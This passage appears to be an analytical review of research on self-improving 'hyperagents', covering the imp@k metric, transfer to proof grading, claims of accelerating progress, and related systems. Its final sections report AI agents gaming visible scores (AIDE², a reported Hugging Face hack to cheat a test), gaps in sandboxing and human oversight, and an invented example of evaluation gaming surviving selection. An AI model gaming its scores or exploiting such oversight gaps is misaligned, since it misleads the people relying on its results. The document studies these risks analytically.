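The shape of the score curve doesn't show whether the meta agent became better at improving, either. Scores can jump late in a run because one lucky edit repairs the answer format. They can also level off while the meta agent is still getting better, because the remaining gains are harder to find. Lu argues more generally that you can't tell from a stronger final agent which part of the process changed, and proposes judging an improver by how well its descendants perform. For a fair comparison, two improvers need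 the same starting state, resources and budget.

Zhang and colleagues had already compared the full system with one whose meta agent never changed, and the full system did far better at paper review and robot reward design. Changing the meta agent therefore helped in those two areas, but the changes might not have helped elsewhere. For example, a warning in its prompt about accepting too many papers might help a meta agent improve paper reviewers but nothing else. To find out whether the hyperagents had learned something more general, the researchers moved them to a task area they had never worked on.

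### A score for the meta agent

The measure is called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$ starts with a task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new task agents by editing $A$ or its descendants. The gain from $A$ to the best of them is the meta agent's score:

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}) = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} \text{Evaluate}(A', \mathcal{T}) - \text{Evaluate}(A, \mathcal{T})$$

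$\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new task agents, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tasks, and $\mathcal{G}$ the procedure for producing agents, such as the DGM's or the hyperagents'. If $A$ scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, then imp@50 is 0.35.

Taken literally, the formula means picking the best agent on the same tasks that measure the gain, so luck would inflate the result. If 50 graders were each right 55% of the time in the long run and made independent mistakes, the luckiest would score about 66% on a test of 100 solutions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the agent with the best validation score and reporting its score on the test set, where luck in validation doesn't help.

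$M$ makes all of the edits itself. It can still change the meta agent's code in a child, but that code never runs:

$$a' = M.\text{Modify}(a, \mathcal{A})$$

If the meta agent could change during the test, the score would reflect both how good it was at the start and how much it learned on the new task. A poor meta agent might improve itself after ten iterations and score as well as a good one. This is plausible because even the initial hyperagent learned to grade mathematics in longer runs where its meta agent could change.

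Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that imp@k counts every point of gain equally, even though going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because all the task agents started from the same score. But that score was zero, which affects how the gains should be interpreted.

### Grading olympiad solutions

The new task area was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems, solutions and expert grades come from IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). For each task, the agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and guidelines for grading that particular problem. It has to choose one of four grades:

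| Grade | Label | What the solution contains |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | A complete and rigorous proof |
| 6 | Almost | A sound main argument with minor errors or small gaps |
| 1 | Partial | Substantial progress of a kind the guidelines list |
| 0 | Incorrect | No such progress, or a fundamental flaw |

The score is the share of solutions to which the agent gives exactly the same grade as the expert. Giving a perfect solution a 6 therefore lowers the score as much as giving it a 0. The researchers randomly drew 100 tasks each for training, validation and testing.

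Matching individual grades is difficult even with a carefully written prompt. ProofAutoGrader, the human-written grader from the same paper as the benchmark, scored 0.670 on the 100 test tasks. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports a high correlation between this grader and human experts in a separate evaluation of 14 models, based on 840 solutions. But errors in individual grades can cancel out when averaged over many solutions, so a grader can rank models well and still misgrade many solutions. The paper recommends adding human checks where individual grades must be accurate.

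The initial task agent scored zero. Its prompt contains the problem and the solution, but no instruction to grade and no list of possible answers. A model that reads an olympiad problem under the instruction "You are an agent" may well try to solve it, as early versions in one of the longer runs did.

In the published code, ProofAutoGrader converts its numerical grade into the word "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect" before returning it, so the scoring code evidently expects a word. A task agent that answered "7" for a perfect solution might therefore have scored nothing, even though its grade was right. A meta agent can discover this by reading the past results, but until it does, good mathematical judgement does little to raise the score.

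### Choosing which hyperagents to move

Each of the five runs on paper review and robot reward design had filled an archive with hyperagents, and Zhang and colleagues took one from each. They wanted good improvers, which needn't be the versions with the highest task scores. They therefore ranked each candidate by how much its descendants had improved on it, a measure they call the growth score:

$$G = \frac{0.6^{d_1}(s_1 - s_0) + \dots + 0.6^{d_n}(s_n - s_0)}{n}$$

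Here $n$ is the number of descendants, $s_0$ is the candidate's own score, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the descendants' scores, and $d_1$ to $d_n$ count the generations from the candidate to each of them. Take an agent that scores 0.40 and has two children and one grandchild:

| Descendant | Score | Gain | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Second child | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
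| Grandchild | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.072 |

The contributions add up to 0.162, and dividing by three gives a growth score of 0.054.

The multiplier shrinks with distance because the agent's own meta agent made only the two children. A child's meta agent, which may have been better or worse than the original, made the grandchild, so the original deserves less credit for it. The researchers considered only agents with at least three descendants, to reduce the effect of chance.

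The growth score favours agents that score badly themselves. If the agent in the example had scored 0.10 instead of 0.40, with the same three descendants, its growth score would have been 0.21, almost four times as high. A version with a broken paper reviewer could therefore rank near the top if its children happened to repair it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure doesn't reward a bad start, because it pools the results of an agent and its descendants without subtracting the agent's own score.

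This weakness could have led to a poor choice of hyperagents, but it is very unlikely to have inflated their results in the new area, because the choice used no grading data. If anything, a better rule might have found hyperagents that transferred better.

The researchers selected agents from the five DGM-custom runs in the same way. They used DGM-custom because it had made larger gains than the original DGM in paper review and robot reward design.

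### The results after 50 iterations

The hyperagents from earlier runs had a median imp@50 of 0.630. Their task agents initially scored zero on grading because they had evolved to review papers and write reward functions. After 50 iterations with the meta agent held fixed, all five had produced a working grader. The worst scored 0.540 and the best 0.630, which is also the median, so at least three of the five reached the top score.

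Under the same conditions, the initial hyperagent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, and its best run reached 0.130. When the DGM's procedure replaced the hyperagents', all five runs from the initial agent ended at zero. The transfer hyperagents' worst run beat the initial hyperagent's best by 41 points, a gap far too large to be explained by luck in a single run.

Testing hyperagents from five separate runs matters because results in this field vary a lot. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested two methods in which agents improve by storing memories, and found that the outcome could differ so much between runs that a single run was a poor guide. The hyperagents from all five runs transferred successfully, but the runs were closely related, with the same starting program, source tasks and editing model.

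The agents from DGM-custom had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DGM-custom's earlier gains depended on the instructions people had written for each area, so the agents had little general skill that could transfer.

That is probably right, but it makes the comparison rather one-sided. A hyperagent's instructions for finding improvements are in its own code and move with it, while DGM-custom keeps them in a fixed prompt outside the agent. In the grading test, DGM-custom's agents apparently ran under the original DGM's procedure, which is written to improve coding ability. A person could have adapted the DGM-custom prompt to grading in a few minutes. The zero therefore shows that DGM-custom's agents couldn't improve graders without suitable instructions, but not that hyperagents do it better than the DGM would with a suitable prompt.

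### Which part had improved

The 0.630 result alone doesn't show that the meta agent was responsible, because the researchers had moved the whole program, including the old task agent. A paper reviewer and a mathematics grader both read a technical document and return one of a few verdicts, so the old task agent might already have had a good procedure for judging documents, and that procedure might have needed only small changes.

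Zhang and colleagues tested this by combining parts of the transfer hyperagents with parts of the initial one.

| Task agent | Meta agent | Median gain on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.000 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.100 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. When paired with the bare starting task agent, it produced graders nearly as good as those from the complete hyperagent. The difference between 0.620 and 0.630 is one solution out of 100, which is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

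The transferred task agent seemed to help a little when the initial meta agent did the editing, perhaps because better error handling made its answers readable slightly more often. But the benefit is uncertain, because the result of 0.100 is below the 0.130 that one run reached with neither part transferred.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the improver itself had changed. The foundation model was the same in every condition, the task agent was the same in the two conditions that differed by 62 points, and the meta agent didn't change during the test. So something in the transferred meta agent's code must have made the same model much better at improving a grader.

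*VERSE* (2026) describes a similar result for a system with an optimizer, its counterpart to the meta agent. The optimizer evolved on SWE-rebench, a set of software repair tasks, and then moved to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With the inherited optimizer, the system scored higher than every version with a fixed optimizer. Even when the task-solving part restarted from blank, one configuration roughly matched the best earlier score. *VERSE* attributes the transfer to skills, notes and tools for diagnosing failures, while the task-solving part remained specific to its original area. Both areas involve software, so they are closer to each other than paper review and robots are to mathematics.

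Task agents do sometimes transfer. *SelfImprove-Bench* took agents that HyperAgents had refined on one game and tested them, without further editing, on another game of the same general type. Scores rose in two of six cases. An agent refined on a combat game raised the farming score from 1.048 to 1.191, slightly above the 1.179 of an agent refined on farming itself. The agent refined on farming did not improve the combat score, and the three remaining scores fell. The initial agents could already play all of the games to some degree, so these tests didn't start from complete failure as the grading test did.

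### What the meta agent may have learned

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general abilities, particularly the performance tracking and memory that hyperagents had built in earlier runs. A plainer explanation is that the transferred meta agents had learned to look at past results and fix whatever stopped the answers from counting.

The starting meta agent's one-sentence prompt includes neither the results nor a description of the task, so the model can spend all 50 iterations tidying code without learning that the task agent should return one of four words. Any meta agent that adds a few of the task agent's wrong answers to the prompt has a large advantage here, even without a tracker, memory or any other skill.

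By a rough estimate, this could explain more than half of the transfer hyperagents' score of 0.630. The best grader from one of the longer runs contains an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve a 7 and another 35% deserve a 0. If that also holds for the test set, a program with no mathematical judgement that always answered "correct" would score about 0.35.

Much of the remaining 0.28 may come from the existing mathematical ability of o4-mini, the model that did the grading. The model can apply that ability once it has a prompt that requests a grade, defines the four options and explains the required answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for such a plain prompt. If it were 0.60, the transferred meta agents would have done little beyond repairing the task description and the format, whereas a score of 0.40 would mean they had contributed a good deal more. Even ProofAutoGrader,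 which uses a detailed prompt written by experts, scored 0.670, not much higher than the transfer hyperagents.

Looking at results and repairing an interface are useful skills for an improver, and it is useful that they carried over to a new area. But a system can learn these skills once and then have nothing further to gain from them, so they would be much weaker evidence that the meta agent keeps getting better at finding improvements.

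Grading proofs was also a convenient test because it is closely related to paper review. The lesson from paper review that explicit criteria work better than general attitudes applies almost unchanged to grading proofs, and a transferred meta agent's prompt or stored notes could contain it. One successful transfer between such similar tasks can't establish that a meta agent would do as well on tasks such as planning experiments or writing poetry, where there is no short list of correct answers.

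### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control would be to repair the interface before the test by giving the initial task agent one extra sentence that asks for a grade and lists the four permitted words. Both meta agents would then start from a working grader and a score well above zero. If the transferred meta agent still gained much more over 50 iterations, it would have to be better at improving the grading itself.

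Other experiments suggest that gains are much smaller when the starting agent works. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *FreeEvolve*, ran HyperAgents on four benchmarks with competent starting agents:

| Benchmark | Start | After HyperAgents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer conversations) | 33.3% | 36.8% | 3.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 55.4% | 59.6% | 4.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive games) | 61.0% | 72.1% | 11.1 |
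| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.9% | 82.5% | 1.6 |

These figures measure the whole system after a single search on each benchmark, so they aren't imp@k scores, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. But they suggest that a jump of 60 points depends heavily on starting with a broken agent. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* reports that the memory-based agents even got worse when the starting agent was already strong.

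A second control would change only the initial meta agent's prompt, for example by adding the task description, the latest score and ten wrong answers. If the agent then matched the transferred meta agents, reading results would explain the original difference between them. *Predict Before You Modify*, which builds on the released HyperAgents code, starts from a somewhat more informative prompt. That prompt includes the instruction that the benchmark will evaluate the modification, so the edit "must change how tasks are solved", which rules out spending an iteration on tidying code.

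The closest test of this kind is in *SelfSearch* (2026), which describes a system for improving coding agents. In one condition, the initial agent made every edit but could read the records of earlier attempts. In another, improved agents made the edits without those records. The table shows how far average success on SWE-bench Verified fell below that of the full system in each condition, for two underlying models.

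| What the researchers removed | Loss with GPT | Loss with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Changes to the improver | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |

The two losses are small and about the same size. An improver that never changed but could read the records did nearly as well as one that evolved, and with GPT it did slightly better in one of the search's lineages. Coding may be a special case, because the same agent solves the tasks and makes the edits, and a capable coding agent needs less help. But the result is a reason to expect that the 62-point gap in grading would shrink a great deal if the initial meta agent could also read the past results.

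A comparison in *SelfImprove-Bench* suggests the same. HyperDSH, the system explicitly allowed to change its own improver, scored 1.326 with an evolving improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. The fixed improver did worse but was still competitive.

Researchers could also check whether the meta agent had learned anything from experience. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model that edited the hyperagents, could probably write a much better prompt than "Modify any part of the codebase" without seeing any results. Researchers could ask it for one and use that prompt as another starting meta agent. If this meta agent did as well as the transferred ones, the model could have supplied at the start what 100 iterations of evolution produced.

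Kong and colleagues included this control for their own system, FreeEvolve. They evolved a text file of instructions, rather than a meta agent's code, for a coding agent to follow when it improves other agents. They then froze the instructions and used them to improve fresh task agents. The evolved instructions raised held-out scores by 2.2 to 13.8 points, compared with at most 1.1 points for the original ones. They also did better on all four benchmarks than a version that a language model had rewritten without any data.

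The instructions also worked outside the area in which they evolved. Instructions evolved on τ³-bench alone raised scores from 55.4% to 64.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 61.0% to 71.0% on ARC-AGI-3, at least as high as instructions evolved directly on those benchmarks. This is cleaner evidence that an improver can learn general lessons from experience, because the starting agents already worked and the comparison included a sensible alternative. But it concerns a different system, so it can't show that the hyperagents had learned such lessons in their runs.

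Zhang and colleagues name tracking and memory as the likely causes of the transfer, but the component test examines the meta agent only as a whole, so it can't confirm which of its tools mattered. Removing parts of the transferred meta agents could help answer this. One version could keep only the code for reading results, another could keep everything except that code, and both could be compared with the complete agent. Emptying the memory would show whether notes about paper review were helping with mathematics.

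A fair comparison would also need equal budgets. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cites imp@k as a precedent for measuring an improver separately from the agents it produces, but notes that the same number of generations can use very different amounts of resources. It recommends plotting the gain against evaluation calls, tokens and computing time. A transferred meta agent that reads old results before every edit may use several times as many tokens in 50 iterations as the initial one. Extra tokens alone probably wouldn't have been enough for a meta agent to succeed without information about what the task was, but they could matter much more once both meta agents start from a working grader.

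## Whether the gains accumulate or accelerate

The transfer test showed that a meta agent can learn something in one area that makes it a better improver in another. Separate measurements are needed to show whether gains build up from run to run and whether each round of improvement speeds up the next.

Gains carry over if an improver with experience in one area beats the original improver in a new area. A single fair comparison can show this, and the imp@50 test was one, regardless of what exactly the meta agent had learned.

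Gains accumulate across runs if each additional run helps the hyperagent with later tasks. To test this, researchers could give the same new task and budget to a fresh hyperagent and to others that had already worked in one, two or three areas. If three earlier runs helped no more than one, the hyperagent learned something useful in the first run but nothing in the later runs that transferred to the new task.

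The rate of gain rises if the same resources buy more improvement each time. For round $n$, the rate is

$$r_n = \frac{g_n}{c_n}$$

where $g_n$ is the gain and $c_n$ is the cost in tokens, money or computing time. Acceleration means that $r_1 < r_2 < r_3$, and so on. With equal costs, three invented series look like this:

| Gain in each round, in points | Total | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
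| 10, 6, 3 | 19 | Falls |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | Stays the same |
| 10, 12, 15 | 37 | Rises |

The gains accumulate in every row but accelerate only in the last. Even that acceleration would disappear if the second round used twice the resources of the first, since its 12 points would amount to only 6 for the same resources that produced 10 in the first round.

Accuracy is an awkward scale for measuring acceleration because it stops at 100%. A grader that is already right 90% of the time can't gain another 12 points, however good its meta agent has become. A test could instead take meta agents from iterations 50, 100 and 150 of a run, give each the same weak task agent, and count how many iterations each needs to raise that agent's score to 0.60. If the counts were 40, 20 and 8, the later meta agents would be improving the task agent faster.

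Zhang and colleagues compared the initial meta agent with one later version from each run. Two points can show that the meta agent got better, but not whether it was still improving at the end or whether one early edit produced all the improvement.

### Two hundred iterations of grading

Zhang and colleagues tested whether gains accumulate by running the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. Some runs started from transfer hyperagents, which had already worked on paper review and robot reward design, and others started from the initial hyperagent. This time the meta agent could keep changing. The table compares the results with those of the 50-iteration transfer test.

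| Starting hyperagent | Meta agent | Iterations | Median test score | Worst and best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Fixed | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Transfer | Fixed | 50 | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Initial | Can change | 200 | 0.610 | 0.510–0.680 |
| Transfer | Can change | 200 | 0.640 | 0.550–0.720 |

After 200 iterations, the hyperagents with earlier experience led by 0.030, or three solutions out of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. With five runs, the order could easily have been reversed. Because the runs vary so much, reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 90 runs of each kind.

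With the initial hyperagent, the median rose from zero in the 50-iteration runs, where the meta agent was fixed, to 0.610 in the 200-iteration runs, where it could change. With transfer hyperagents, the same two changes raised the median only from 0.630 to 0.640. Their best run improved from 0.630 to 0.720, but the typical run seems to have had little left to gain after the first 50 iterations.

Earlier experience therefore seems mainly to have saved time. Zhang and colleagues also report faster progress from the transfer hyperagents, which could matter a lot when each iteration is expensive. But the initial hyperagent nearly caught up by learning on the grading task itself, so there is little sign that the advantage keeps growing.

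Zhang and colleagues reply that small gains deserve more credit at this level, where progress is harder. This is a fair reason to value a real three-point gain more highly, but it isn't evidence that the gain is real.

The experiment also includes only one move between areas, so even a large and significant lead would not have shown whether a hyperagent that went on from grading to a fourth or fifth area would do better still.

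### Starting from a grader that people wrote

In another run, Zhang and colleagues paired a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, the human-written grader, as the task agent. This is a harder test because the meta agent can't easily raise the score by fixing the answer format. After 200 iterations, the score on the 100 test solutions had risen from 0.670 to 0.700.

Three more correct grades could be luck, so Zhang and colleagues also tested both graders on all of IMO-GradingBench, which has about 1,000 solutions. The earlier version had an accuracy of 0.561, and the new version, which they call BetterGrader, reached 0.601. Both scores are about ten points lower than on the test set, so that set must contain solutions that are easier to grade than those in the benchmark as a whole.

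The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of exact matches with the expert's grade:

| Expert's grade | Solutions | ProofAutoGrader | BetterGrader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7) | 300 | 275 | 257 | −18 |
| Almost (6) | 162 | 13 | 43 | +30 |
| Partial (1) | 238 | 47 | 72 | +25 |

On the remaining solutions, which experts had marked incorrect, the number of matches hardly changed.

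ProofAutoGrader tended to grade solutions as either fully correct or worthless. It gave full marks to 98 of the 162 nearly correct solutions and nothing to 137 of the 238 that deserved partial credit. BetterGrader cut these mistakes to 70 and 106, but it denied full marks to 43 perfect solutions, compared with 25 for ProofAutoGrader. It still misgraded more than two thirds of the solutions in the middle grades.

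The average distance from the expert's grade fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175. These figures must be fractions of the seven-point scale, because about 44% of ProofAutoGrader's grades were wrong, each by at least one point, which would make the average at least 0.44 if it were measured in points. The improvement is therefore about 0.02 points per solution.

Accuracy rose by four percentage points with little effect on the average error because most of the corrected mistakes were small. Correcting a 7 to a 6, or a 0 to a 1, moves the grade by only one point. If every correction had been that size, 40 extra matches per 1,000 solutions should have cut the average error by about 0.006. It fell by half as much, so some of BetterGrader's other grades must have moved further from the experts'. The new grader is better for someone who needs exact grades, but the two are almost equally good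 for someone who averages grades over many solutions.

All the edits that produced BetterGrader change its prompt. One requires the grader to list every milestone that the guidelines reward and check each one before giving a zero, which is consistent with the gain on partial credit. A later, stricter edit gives no credit for proving 80% of what a milestone requires. According to the prompt, only about 6% of solutions deserve the grade "almost". The share in the whole benchmark is about 16%, so the meta agent gave the grader a poor estimate, but the grader still got better at grading these solutions.

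The rise in accuracy on the full benchmark is probably not chance. Both graders marked the same solutions, and getting 40 more right would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 400 solutions on which exactly one grader was right. But the full benchmark includes the 100 training solutions, whose results the meta agent could read, and the 100 validation solutions used to choose the winning version. If the gain on those 200 was ten percentage points, the gain on the other 800 would be only 2.5 points.

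It is also unclear how much the transferred meta agent contributed, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a run that paired ProofAutoGrader with the initial meta agent. The result shows that the system can improve a decent human-written program, but not that experience from paper review and robotics helped it do so.

### The language of acceleration

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the system "can potentially support self-accelerating progress on any computable task". But in the introduction to the November 2026 version, they say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and call such improvement the long-term motivation for the research. They add that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

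But I expect most readers to remember the abstract, and the paper's conclusion still describes the gains as "compounding across runs". The 200-iteration comparison is too weak to support that claim.

Press coverage and company statements make stronger claims. Der Spiegel (2026) described a future in which AI systems set their own goals and learn to learn better, so that their performance could increase dramatically. It also quoted Anthropic as saying that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement. When the start-up Recursive signed a $410 million computing agreement in July, Amazon (2026) published a statement by Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, that the company's research advantage "will compound". A company could test this forecast by publishing the gain and cost of each successive round.

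Wider research supports accumulation more than acceleration. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), existing studies show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The survey finds no proof yet that improvement reliably accelerates. It also does not count repeated optimisation alone as recursive, which excludes many systems whose scores simply go up.

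### Why progress levels off

Hyperagents can't change the foundation model, the set of tasks or how the system scores them, and these limits probably contribute to the plateau.

The model limits how far a hyperagent can improve, and an editable meta agent is of no use if the model can't make the first working edit. The security study *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried to run hyperagents with three openly available models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three produced only empty or broken edits, so the study switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

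The highest grading scores are close together. The human-written grader scored 0.670 on the test set, its evolved successor 0.700, and the typical graders that evolved from nothing 0.610 and 0.640. The scores may be this close despite the graders' different origins because o4-mini, the model that does the grading, can't judge proofs much better whatever its prompt contains. The experts' grades could also limit the scores if some of them are debatable.

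The fixed task set limits how many mistakes a meta agent can learn from. If a grader is right on 65 of 100 training solutions, the agent has 35 mistakes to study. Once its edits have dealt with the common causes, most of the remaining mistakes may have causes of their own, and a rule that fixes one such mistake may not help the grader with new solutions.

Gains become harder to measure as they shrink. A score based on 100 solutions, as in paper review, is typically off by about five points, so the loop that chooses parents can hardly distinguish a two-point improvement from noise. Reliably detecting a rise from 65% to 67% with independent tests would take about 8,800 solutions per version, though fewer if both versions marked the same ones. Late in a run, the system could be producing real improvements that are too small to show up in its scores.

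Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and scores limit the gains, and propose letting both develop along with the agents. To help find the cause, researchers could take several copies of an archive that has stopped improving and give one a stronger model, another a new set of tasks, and another a much larger validation set. If one copy started to improve again, that would suggest which limit mattered most.

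Changing the evaluator also makes progress harder to measure. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-modifying research agent, mentions a system called Hyra that lets its evaluator evolve. If the evaluator changes between rounds, a rise in score from 0.6 to 0.7 may only mean that the test got easier. Measuring acceleration in such a system requires a second, fixed test that is never used to guide the search.

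### MASS, which also retrains the model

The firmest limit on hyperagents is that the underlying model's weights stay fixed. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS) removes that limit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to change the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They kept the tools and memory around the model fixed, which are much of what hyperagents change.

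Copies of one model do all the work. Each cycle has two stages:

1. The model writes a workflow, which is a plan for a team of copies of itself. The workflow gives each copy a role, instructions and a description of what to hand back, and sets the order in which they work. The team carries out a research task, and the model compares the result with the best one so far. It then uses its own feedback to revise the workflow.
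2. The team carries out each task 18 times under the best workflow. The model ranks the results, and the researchers train it further on records of the 15 best attempts. They remove the workflow from the main prompt first, so the model has to learn to organise a team without being told how.

The retrained model then serves as worker, planner and judge in the next cycle. Lee and colleagues completed two cycles, using eight training tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. For the final comparisons, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the work, and did not use those verdicts in training.

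After one cycle, the model won 53.9% of its comparisons with the original on three tasks that the researchers had held out of training. After two cycles, it won 60.8% against the one-cycle model and 69.9% against the original. The second gain was larger than the first, which is consistent with acceleration.

The 53.9% is thin evidence, however, because it comes from only 30 pairs of results. Each pair was judged six times, but repeated verdicts on one pair are not independent. If the judges mostly agreed with each other, the margin of error could be as large as 18 points. The one-cycle model also won fewer than half of its comparisons on two of the three tasks and owed its overall lead to robotics. A weak first round makes an ordinary second round look like a speed-up. Lee and colleagues do not claim that these figures are statistically significant.

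They also tested the models on public benchmarks, without giving them a workflow:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench | Machine-learning research, scored to 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench | Research from idea to report | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench | Predictive modelling | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
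| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The second cycle brought a larger gain than the first on three of the four research benchmarks. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell slightly.

The biggest rise, on MLR-Bench, came from the model finishing more papers. A missing paper counts as zero, and the model delivered 31 of 60 papers at first, 36 after one cycle and 50 after two. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. This doesn't prove that the papers got worse, because the later model may have been finishing harder tasks.

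The evidence that MASS improved the planner is stronger. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows written by both the original and the one-cycle model. The one-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. The worker was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the workflows. The component test for hyperagents similarly showed that the gain came from the meta agent. Training on solved tasks had made the model better at planning, even though it had not trained on planning separately.

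By contrast, nearly all of the improvement in the model's judging came in the first cycle. It agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. A recursive system's gains can evidently speed up on one measure while slowing down on another.

The gain per unit of computing also cannot be calculated. The training stage of the first cycle took about 19 hours on six Nvidia H100 processors, but that figure excludes the search for workflows, the repeated attempts and the judging. Lee and colleagues list speeding up the gains in each cycle as a goal for future work.

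### AIDE² and the comparison with human speed

In July 2026, Weco AI made a bolder claim in an announcement titled, according to a guide from iCompaas, "AIDE²: The First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement". Weco's earlier agent, AIDE, does machine-learning engineering by writing many candidate programs, testing them and refining the promising ones. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites that agent, as AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* explains.

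The newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that the outer loop took the agent through seven versions in eight days without human help. The result beat two years of tuning by hand. The outer loop chose between versions using a score that the inner agent couldn't see. Over the same period, the share of cases in which the agent gamed its visible score fell from 63% to 34%, although nobody had set this as a goal.

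Beating two years of human work in eight days is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system's improvement is accelerating. A loop that improved the agent by the same amount every day could do the same if it was fast enough from the start. Showing acceleration requires comparing the system's rate of improvement with its own earlier rate.

The outer loop in AIDE² corresponds to the meta agent, and the inner agent to the task agent, so a better inner agent is not necessarily better at improving agents. Weco could test this by putting the first and seventh versions of the inner agent in charge of the outer loop, giving both the same starting agent and budget, and comparing the gains. If the seventh version produced a larger gain, and a later version a larger one still, that would justify the title of Weco's announcement.

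### AI that helps laboratories build new models

Claims that self-improvement is close often rest on a different process, in which people at AI laboratories use current models to build the next ones. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that leading laboratories considered autonomous improvement near. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, each Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

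This process can get past the limits on hyperagents because a laboratory can change the model, the training data, the tests and the amount of computing. But when all of these can change, it is much harder to tell what caused an improvement. Lines of code and spending measure how much researchers use AI, and both could rise steeply without new models arriving any faster. If new models did arrive faster, the reason might be more computing or more staff. Better evidence would be a fall in the time and computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability, along with a comparison of teams that had newer and older AI tools. Hyperagents are a far smaller system, but researchers can swap one meta agent for another while holding everything else constant.

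## Safety precautions and risks

A hyperagent runs code that a foundation model has just written, usually before any person has read it. Zhang and colleagues took seven main precautions:

| Precaution | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Containers with a restricted workspace | Code that deletes or changes files on the host computer | Damage inside the container |
| No general network access | Agents that contact outside computers, send out data or look up answers | The few connections that a run needs |
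| Limits on time, memory and computing | Programs that never stop or use up the machine | Harmful code that runs quickly |
| Hidden test tasks | Agents that learn the answers to the final test | Gaming of the scores used during the run |
| Complete public logs | Changes that nobody can trace afterwards | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Human oversight | Behaviour that the automatic limits miss | Edits that take effect before anyone reads them |
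| Scoring code that agents can't edit | Agents that rewrite their own scores | Flaws already in the scoring |

The agents are only partly isolated from the network. The shell tool can download common software packages from a mirror, and the agents have to reach the foundation models, which run on other companies' computers. Human oversight is also limited, because in the published algorithm no person approves an edit before it takes effect. Overseeing a run therefore means watching it and reading the logs.

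Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mentions a case in which AIs hacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on a test, but those AIs were not hyperagents.

### How a misleading score survives selection

Containers can't protect against evaluation gaming, in which an agent's score rises without any improvement in the ability behind it. Nobody has to intend this. Suppose that the text of some accepted papers still contains the line a conference prints on papers it has published. In this invented example, gaming could take hold as follows:

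1. A meta agent studies past results and tells the reviewer to accept every paper that contains the line.
2. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80, although it is no better at judging papers.
3. Another child of the same parent gets better reviewing criteria and reaches 0.65.
4. With only these three versions in the archive, the loop's next parent is the one that looks for the line about 60% of the time and the better reviewer 33% of the time.
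5. The children of the chosen version inherit the trick.

The loop uses only the score, so a trick worth 20 points beats real progress worth five.

A hidden test can reveal some kinds of gaming. If a reviewer had memorized the decisions on its 100 training papers, its accuracy would drop to about chance on new ones. But a reviewer that relied on the conference's line would also score higher on the test if the test papers contained that line.

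Even when the test reveals a trick, the run is already over, and the loop has been selecting for the training or validation score throughout. The researchers couldn't use the test to guide the search, because the agents could then game that score too.

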